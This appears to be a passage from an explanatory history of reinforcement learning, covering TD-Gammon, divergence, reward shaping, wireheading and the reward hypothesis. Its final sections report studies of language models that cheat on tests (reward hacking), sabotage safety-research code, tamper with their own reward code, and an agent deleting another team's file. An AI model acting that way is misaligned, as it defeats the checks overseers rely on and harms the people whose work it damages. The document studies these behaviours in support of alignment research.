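Version 2.1 played all its games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, who trailed until he moved ahead in the last game. These samples are very small. Even if every game counted for a single point, luck would typically shift the score of a 40-game match between equal players by about six points, and gammons and doubled stakes increase the swings. The scores show that the program could compete with experts, but not that it was as good as Robertie or that each version was stronger than the one before.

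Analyzing individual moves gives better evidence. In a "rollout", a computer plays out each candidate position thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, used rollouts to study dozens of TD-Gammon's games. He concluded that its judgement of complex positions was far better than his own, although he could still beat it on technical points in the endgame.

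The program also changed how people open the game. For 30 years, experts had used the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 to "slot", moving a single checker to a valuable point where the opponent could easily hit it. In 1992, Robertie published a TD-Gammon rollout that favoured moving up one of the two rearmost checkers instead. A few top players won tournaments with this move, and by 1995 the slot had almost disappeared from tournament play. TD-Gammon's rollouts partly rely on the judgement they are supposed to check, so the tournament wins are useful independent evidence.

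### Tesauro's explanations

To choose good moves, TD-Gammon only had to rank positions correctly, which doesn't require the correct values that the convergence theorems guarantee. Its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while the difference between a good move and a slightly worse one is usually much smaller. Tesauro argues that the errors mostly cancel because all the positions the program can reach in one move are similar, so the network's estimates are off by about the same amount and the ranking is still correct. His 1992 paper gives an example of two moves whose true chances of winning are 0.846 and 0.840. Estimates of 0.842 and 0.843 are very accurate but lead to the wrong move, while estimates of 0.719 and 0.621 are far off but lead to the right one.

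The dice also help. TD-Gammon always chose the move that looked best, which on the runway could leave the rat eating crumbs forever. In backgammon, the dice keep taking the game into new positions whichever moves the players choose. They also help to bring every game to an end, even between random players, so every game produces a reward. In a game without dice, two untrained copies could repeat the same moves endlessly and learn nothing. The dice also make the true value of a position change smoothly, since a small change on the board usually makes only a small difference to the chance of winning. A network can learn these smooth changes more easily than the abrupt wins and losses of chess.

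Tesauro's third explanation is that the network learned simple ideas before complex ones. In the first few thousand games, it learned rules such as "blots are bad", which a weighted sum of the inputs can express. These rules alone are enough to play better than a typical human beginner. It later learned more complex ideas, such as that the 7 point is valuable early in the game but a liability once the other checkers have come home. Tesauro expected chess and Go to be harder, because the value of a piece in those games depends more on the pieces around it.

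### The learning method or the game?

If the game was so favourable, perhaps the learning method hardly mattered. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested this by replacing TD learning with hill-climbing, one of the simplest search methods. They used a similar network with 20 hidden units and nearly 4,000 weights, all starting at zero. At each step, they added random noise to the current champion's weights to make a challenger, and the two played a few games. If the challenger won nearly all of them, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

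After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair's best networks reached about 45%. They believed this matched Tesauro's 1992 networks, which had never played Pubeval, and concluded that TD learning was not essential. They gave most of the credit to self-play, which always supplies an opponent of the right strength, and to backgammon itself. In their champion's games against itself, each side's chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85% until the two sides' pieces had passed each other. An early mistake therefore rarely decided the game, so later moves still affected the result and the network could learn from them.

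Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, replied by running the missing test. His 1992 network with 20 hidden units won 55.7% against Pubeval, and the one with 40 won 60.2%. He estimated that the 20-unit network would rate 400 to 550 points above the hill-climbers on the scale used for human players, about the gap between an average player and a world-class one. He also repeated the hill-climbing experiment and reached 41%. The weights in his version stayed so small that the network behaved like a plain weighted sum. Pubeval also relies on weighted sums, so he suspected that hill-climbing had found only the simple rules and missed the complex ones.

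Pollack and Blair showed that self-play in backgammon can train a network from scratch to a respectable level without TD learning. Their claim to have matched the 1992 results was wrong, and more practice doesn't explain the difference, since their champion had played more games than Tesauro's 20-unit network. But their hill-climbing method also lacks the gradients that TD(λ) uses to adjust each weight. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from using gradients and how much from learning from successive predictions. In Tesauro's endgame experiments, the choice of λ made almost no difference to the final level of play.

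### How learning can diverge

Watkins had warned that methods without a guarantee could fail, and on other problems they did. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (1995), Boyan and Moore found failures on problems far simpler than backgammon.

In one of them, an agent has to cross a square to its top right corner. Each step covers a twentieth of the square's width and carries a penalty of 0.5, so the lowest possible total penalty from a position (x, y) is 20 − 10x − 10y. Boyan and Moore gave the algorithm the rules, so it didn't have to deal with noise or exploration. It computed the penalty for the best step plus the estimated penalty from there on, at a random sample of positions. It then fitted a smooth formula to the results and repeated the process.

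The estimates diverged with a quadratic function, even though it can represent the true costs exactly. In the early rounds, the costs to be fitted are level across most of the square and drop to zero near the goal. A quadratic can't fit that shape, so its estimates are too low in the corner opposite the goal. In the next round, these low estimates reduce the calculated cost of moving towards that corner, so the estimates around it fall further. The error grows with every round, and the resulting policy leads the agent away from the goal. Neural networks diverged on two other problems. Boyan and Moore noted that the success in backgammon had not been matched in other games, and took this as a possible sign that the approach often fails.

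The runway shows the mechanism with smaller numbers. Suppose the rat stores a single number w and estimates Q(A, run) as w and Q(B, run) as 2w, while the other two actions keep their own table entries. A run from A brings no reward and leads to B, so the target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. For any positive w, this is more than the current estimate, so the update raises w by α · 0.8w. But a higher w also raises the estimate for B, which raises the next target for A. Only a run from B to the cup can stop this, because it brings a real reward of 10. It changes w by α · 2 · (10 − 2w), where the first 2 is the gradient of the estimate for B.

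If the rat always runs on to the cup, the two kinds of update balance at w = 6.25. The estimates are then 6.25 and 12.5 instead of 9 and 10, but they are stable and still favour the right actions. Now suppose the rat turns back on nine out of ten visits to B. For each run from A, the average change in w is about

α · [0.8w + 0.1 × 2 × (10 − 2w)] = α · (2 + 0.4w)

which is positive for every positive w, so w grows without limit. This rat can meet every condition of the 1992 theorem except the one about the table.

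Sutton's lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* call the combination behind such failures the "deadly triad": function approximation, learning from one's own estimates, and off-policy learning. According to the slides, any two are safe, but all three can be unstable. On the runway, removing any one of them stops the growth. If the values were stored in a table, raising the value at A would not change the value at B. If the rat learned only from the rewards it went on to collect, no target could exceed 10. And if it followed the policy it was learning about, it would run to the cup often enough to keep w from growing without limit. Boyan and Moore's algorithm combined all three, since it updated randomly chosen positions instead of those its policy would visit.

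TD-Gammon had only two of the three features that together can make learning diverge. It used a neural network and learned from its own estimates, but it learned about the policy it was following, from the positions that policy reached. This probably helped, although it did not guarantee convergence. *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that methods of this type can also diverge because of nonlinear approximation, which TD-Gammon used.

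### What came later

*Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* (Gordon, 1995) proved convergence for approximators such as k-nearest-neighbour, which estimates a value by averaging the values at the most similar stored points. Averaging can't enlarge the largest error, so each pass still shrinks that error, as it does with a table. The runway formula can enlarge errors because it doubles any error in w at position B. In 1997, John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved that TD learning with linear formulas converges, provided the agent learns about the policy it follows.

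After TD-Gammon, the best-known success without a guarantee was DQN, or deep Q-network, which Google DeepMind developed in the 2010s. It combined Q-learning with a deep neural network and reached human-level play on Atari video games, although it had all three ingredients of the triad. Learning was steadier because DQN stored past steps, learned from random samples of them, and computed its targets from a copy of the network that changed only slowly. Such a copy does not always prevent divergence. In the runway example, if the rat turned back nine times out of ten, w would still grow by a factor of about 1.3 each time the copy was refreshed. Van Hasselt, Doron, Strub and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, took the success of such systems as a sign of at least a partial gap in researchers' understanding.

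Even with a linear formula, Q-learning still has no general guarantee of convergence, as *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) points out. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²*, show that the unmodified algorithm can avoid blowing up if the agent mostly favours actions with higher estimates but still tries every action sometimes. The stren​gth of that preference must adapt to the size of the weights. A rat exploring this way would run on from B more often than it turned back, which kept w stable above. The proof shows only that the expected squared size of the weights stays bounded, so the values need not settle or be correct.

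In *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation*, Wang (2026) builds on Gordon's idea and changes the algorithm instead. One operation compresses the values into a simpler representation and another reconstructs them, and neither can increase the largest error. The method then converges from a single stream of experience, even off-policy. How close the result comes to Q* depends on how well the chosen representation can express Q*.

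## What does a reward-maximizing learner do when its reward is wrong or within its control?

The convergence theorems define the right answer in terms of the reward. Q* gives the best return available under the reward function R, which is part of the MDP, like the transition probabilities. If a designer changes R, Q* changes too, and Q-learning converges to the new Q* under the same conditions as before. The proofs hold whether or not R rewards the behaviour the designer intended.

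TD-Gammon's only reward was the result of the game, which fit its purpose well. Most tasks don't come with such a suitable reward, and two things can go wrong. The designer may specify the wrong reward (reward misspecification), or the agent may gain control of the reward signal (wireheading). *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) lists these as separate sources of misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. Both problems follow from the definition of Q*, whether or not alignment researchers took the idea from the papers of 1989–1995.

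### What researchers said at the time

The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, by Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Andrew Moore, calls the field's promise "beguiling" because a designer could program an agent by reward and punishment without working out how to do the task. The obstacles it mentions at that point are computational. In its formal model, the reward is a number that the agent receives from the environment. Researchers in robotics were less hopeful, and some pointed out that the designer's knowledge of the task was still there, hidden in the reward function and often in an ad hoc form.

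Humphrys (1996) warned in a Cambridge PhD thesis, *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, that a learner may maximise its rewards in "unexpected and unwelcome ways". His simulated house robot had to vacuum, put out fires, follow strangers and return to its plug to recharge. One reward function he tried accidentally made it best for the robot to jump in and out of the plug non-stop. The version in the thesis gives the robot only 0.1 points for arriving at the plug, compared with 1 for picking up dirt and 5 for putting out a fire.

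For Humphrys, the promise of reinforcement learning was still that rewards would be easier to design than behaviour. *Tiered Reward*, a 2024 paper by Zhou, Raman, Littman and colleagues, describes designing good reward functions as "generally hard".

### A bonus that backfires

Suppose the runway's designer wants the rat to find the cup sooner, and adds a bonus of 3 every time it runs from A to B. Extra rewards of this kind, meant to guide a learner towards the real goal, are known as reward shaping. A rat that runs straight to the cup now earns 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. But a rat that turns back at B can collect the bonus again two steps later, and again two steps after that. If it never stops, its return from A is

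3 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.81² × 3 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8

At B, turning back is worth 0.9 × 15.8 ≈ 14.2 and the cup is still worth 10, so the best policy is to run back and forth forever. Under the original rewards, this rat earns nothing, so it does worse than one that eats the crumb.

A bonus of 2 would have been harmless, because turning back would then be worth at most 0.9 × (2 + 0.9 × 10) = 9.9, just less than the 10 for the cup. Looping becomes the better choice once the bonus exceeds about 2.1. At γ = 0.99, the threshold drops to about 0.2. A more patient learner loses less by delaying the cup, so a smaller error in the reward can mislead it.

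The same thing happened with a simulated bicycle in 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). On each lap, it earned a reward for riding towards the goal and received no penalty for riding back.

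### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

The general remedy came from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent thus receives a bonus for reaching a state with a high potential and loses it on leaving. On the runway, let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 3.33, with zero potential after the trial ends. The rat still earns a bonus of 0.9 × 3.33 = 3 for running from A to B, but it now receives a penalty of 3.33 for leaving B, whether it goes back to A or on to the cup. One lap of the loop therefore earns it 3 − 0.9 × 3.33 = 0.

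| Action | Original value | With the bonus | With bonus and charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, crumb | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, run | 9 | 15.8 | 9 |
| B, run | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |
| B, back | 8.1 | 14.2 | 4.77 |

In the last column, both values at B are 3.33 lower than the original ones, so the rat still prefers the cup. Shaping of this kind preserves the order of the actions in any MDP. In the proof Klassen sets out, subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of Bellman's equation turns it into Bellman's equation for the shaped rewards, so the shaped Q-values are the original ones minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, subtracting it can't change their order.

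Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without knowing more about the MDP, a designer can't be sure that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, won't make the best policy worse under the original rewards. The bonus of 2 was safe only because of the particular numbers in the runway example.

The ideal potential would be V*. With Φ(A) = 9 and Φ(B) = 10, the immediate reward at A is −8 for the crumb and 0 for running, and at B it is 0 for the cup and −1.9 for turning back. A rat that cared only about immediate reward, like the one in the older theory of animal learning, would then choose correctly everywhere. A designer who knew V* would not need learning, but even a rough guess at V* can speed learning up. In one of the test problems, the agent has to cross a grid on which each move goes the intended way with a probability of at least 0.8. The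 potential is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, which is roughly the negative of the number of steps left.

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the designer's original reward, so if that reward was wrong, the shaped reward has the same fault.

### Can one number express a goal?

Anyone who designs a reward assumes that some reward would correctly express the goal. Sutton later stated this assumption as the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum over time of a single number the agent receives.

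Watkins has come to call return "an artificial construct". In his account, people actually have preferences among paths through the world. Dynamic programming needs the value of a path to be the sum of the values of its parts, and preferences needn't have that form. If m paths lead into a state and n paths lead out of it, there are m·n complete paths, and someone could value each of them differently. But a sum can use only m + n values, one for each path in and each path out. With ten of each, 20 numbers would have to determine the values of 100 paths.

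Suppose a shopper can get either milk or bread on the way to the middle of a shop, and either one again on the way out. Getting one of each is worth 1, and getting two of the same is worth 0. These values can't be sums of separate rewards for each choice. If they were, milk–milk and bread–bread together would be worth as much as milk–bread and bread–milk, since both pairs contain the same four choices, but the first pair is worth 0 and the second is worth 2.

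Enlarging the state solves this problem. If "in the middle with milk" and "in the middle with bread" are different states, the reward for picking up bread can depend on what is already in the basket. A single number can then express the goal, but the table grows with everything the agent has to remember. Watkins lists this among the reasons state spaces become too large to learn.

In 2021, David Abel and colleagues proved that for some tasks, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can capture what the designer wants. For example, suppose trials on the runway can start at either position, and the designer wants a rat that always eats the same food but doesn't mind which food it is. The two acceptable policies are always going to the cup and always going to A to eat the crumb. If a reward makes both policies best, then both actions at A are best, and so are both actions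 at B. A rat that eats the crumb when it starts at A but goes to the cup when it starts at B is then also following a best policy, although the designer didn't want that.

In 2023, Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out when the reward hypothesis holds. The preferences that define a goal must satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, plus a further condition on how they treat delay. The hypothesis therefore holds for only some goals, and a designer who relies on it is assuming that the goal meets these conditions.

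### Taking over the signal

Now remove the bonus and give the rat a new action at A. It can short-circuit its own reward sensor, which registers a reward of 2 and leaves the rat where it is. Doing this forever is worth

2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20

compared with 9 for running to the cup. A rat that starts at B, one step from the food, does best to turn round, because going back to the sensor is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 and the cup is worth 10. The sensor doesn't have to pay well, either. At A, even 0.95 a time would beat the cup, although that is less than the reward for a crumb, because the trial never ends.

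The idea of an animal that gives up everything else for such a signal goes back to a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner. They implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let them switch on the current by pressing a lever. When the electrode was in certain regions, rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour. In later experiments, some hungry rats chose the lever over food.

Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook excludes such cases by definition. It places the computation of reward outside the agent, because the reward defines the agent's task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. That is a sensible way to set up a problem, but it can't stop a physical robot from reaching its own wiring. Mathematically, the short circuit is one more action with a known reward, not an error, and the altered runway is an ordinary MDP. The convergence theorem applies to it, and one of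 the theorem's conditions is that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the short circuit.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave an early formal treatment of this problem in 2011. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite everything it observes, and argued that an agent built to maximise reward would use it. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues analysed a possible defence, in which the agent judges its plans by its current reward function instead of by the rewards it expects to receive. A rat built this way would predict that shorting the sensor brings no food and give that plan a score of 0. But it needs a model of the world to make that prediction. Q-learning has no such model, so it can judge its actions only by the rewards it receives.

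### Does reward become the goal?

Some alignment researchers object that reward in training strengthens whatever behaviour led to it, and that the trained agent need not care about reward at all. Reward and food always came together on the original runway, so training would have favoured a rat that seeks food exactly as much as one that seeks reward. The two rats would behave differently only once a sensor was within reach.

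The runway example partly supports them. After ten runs to the cup, a rat's value for running from A is about 8.9. If the new action starts with a value of 0 and the rat always picks the action with the highest value, it will never touch the sensor and will keep running to the cup, even though the sensor is worth more than twice as much.

But four tries at shorting the sensor would change this. With α = 0.5, the value of shorting it rises to about 5.0, 7.5, 8.8 and then 9.4, which is higher than the value of running. From then on, the rat will short the sensor every time. If the rat acts at random one step in ten, choosing equally among the three actions at A, it will make its fourth try after about 120 visits to A on average.

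So the objection is right about learners that explore little, and the wireheading argument is right about learners that meet the theorem's conditions. No physical agent could fully meet those conditions, because one that tried everything would soon destroy itself. However, a planning agent that chooses whichever plan has the highest predicted reward has reward as its goal by construction. If it has an accurate model that includes the sensor, it can work out the figure of 20 without ever having tried the action.

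Language models don't clearly belong to either side. Before reinforcement learning begins, they are trained on text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it. A model could therefore start with some tendency to think about reward, which reinforcement learning could strengthen. For this reason, some who make the objection now consider reward-seeking more likely than they once did, though they still don't expect ordinary training to produce it.

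### Evidence from current models

Developers train today's language models partly by reinforcement learning, but mostly not by Q-learning. The usual algorithms, which the theorems of 1992 and 1994 don't cover, adjust the model directly to make outputs that earned a high reward more likely. The framework still applies, in that a developer chooses a reward, which may be an automatic check or a score from another model, and training favours whatever scores well.

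If the check that determines the reward is faulty, training can favour cheating. In an experiment Anthropic published in November 2025, researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned a high reward. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in unrelated tests. When asked to work on code for safety research, it attempted sabotage in 12% of runs. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This fits the view that reward shapes a learner without fixing its goals, since the model was rewarded for the same cheating in both cases but generalized differently.

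Researchers call such cheating reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it for AI agents as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, and plants detectable loopholes in tasks so that a program can count how often models use them. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave a rate of 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports some cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

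These figures cover more than wireheading. As Faisal describes the Gray Swan test, it counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using. That case is more like the rat with the badly designed bonus than the rat with the sensor.

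Cheating doesn't show that a model is pursuing reward, either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did so if the teammate's work had been accepted. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". An agent aiming only to get its work accepted would have little reason to copy a rejected cheat, so imitation seems to explain at least part of the behaviour.

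In a more direct test in 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of gaming, then gave it a task in which it could alter the code that computed its reward. It did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.
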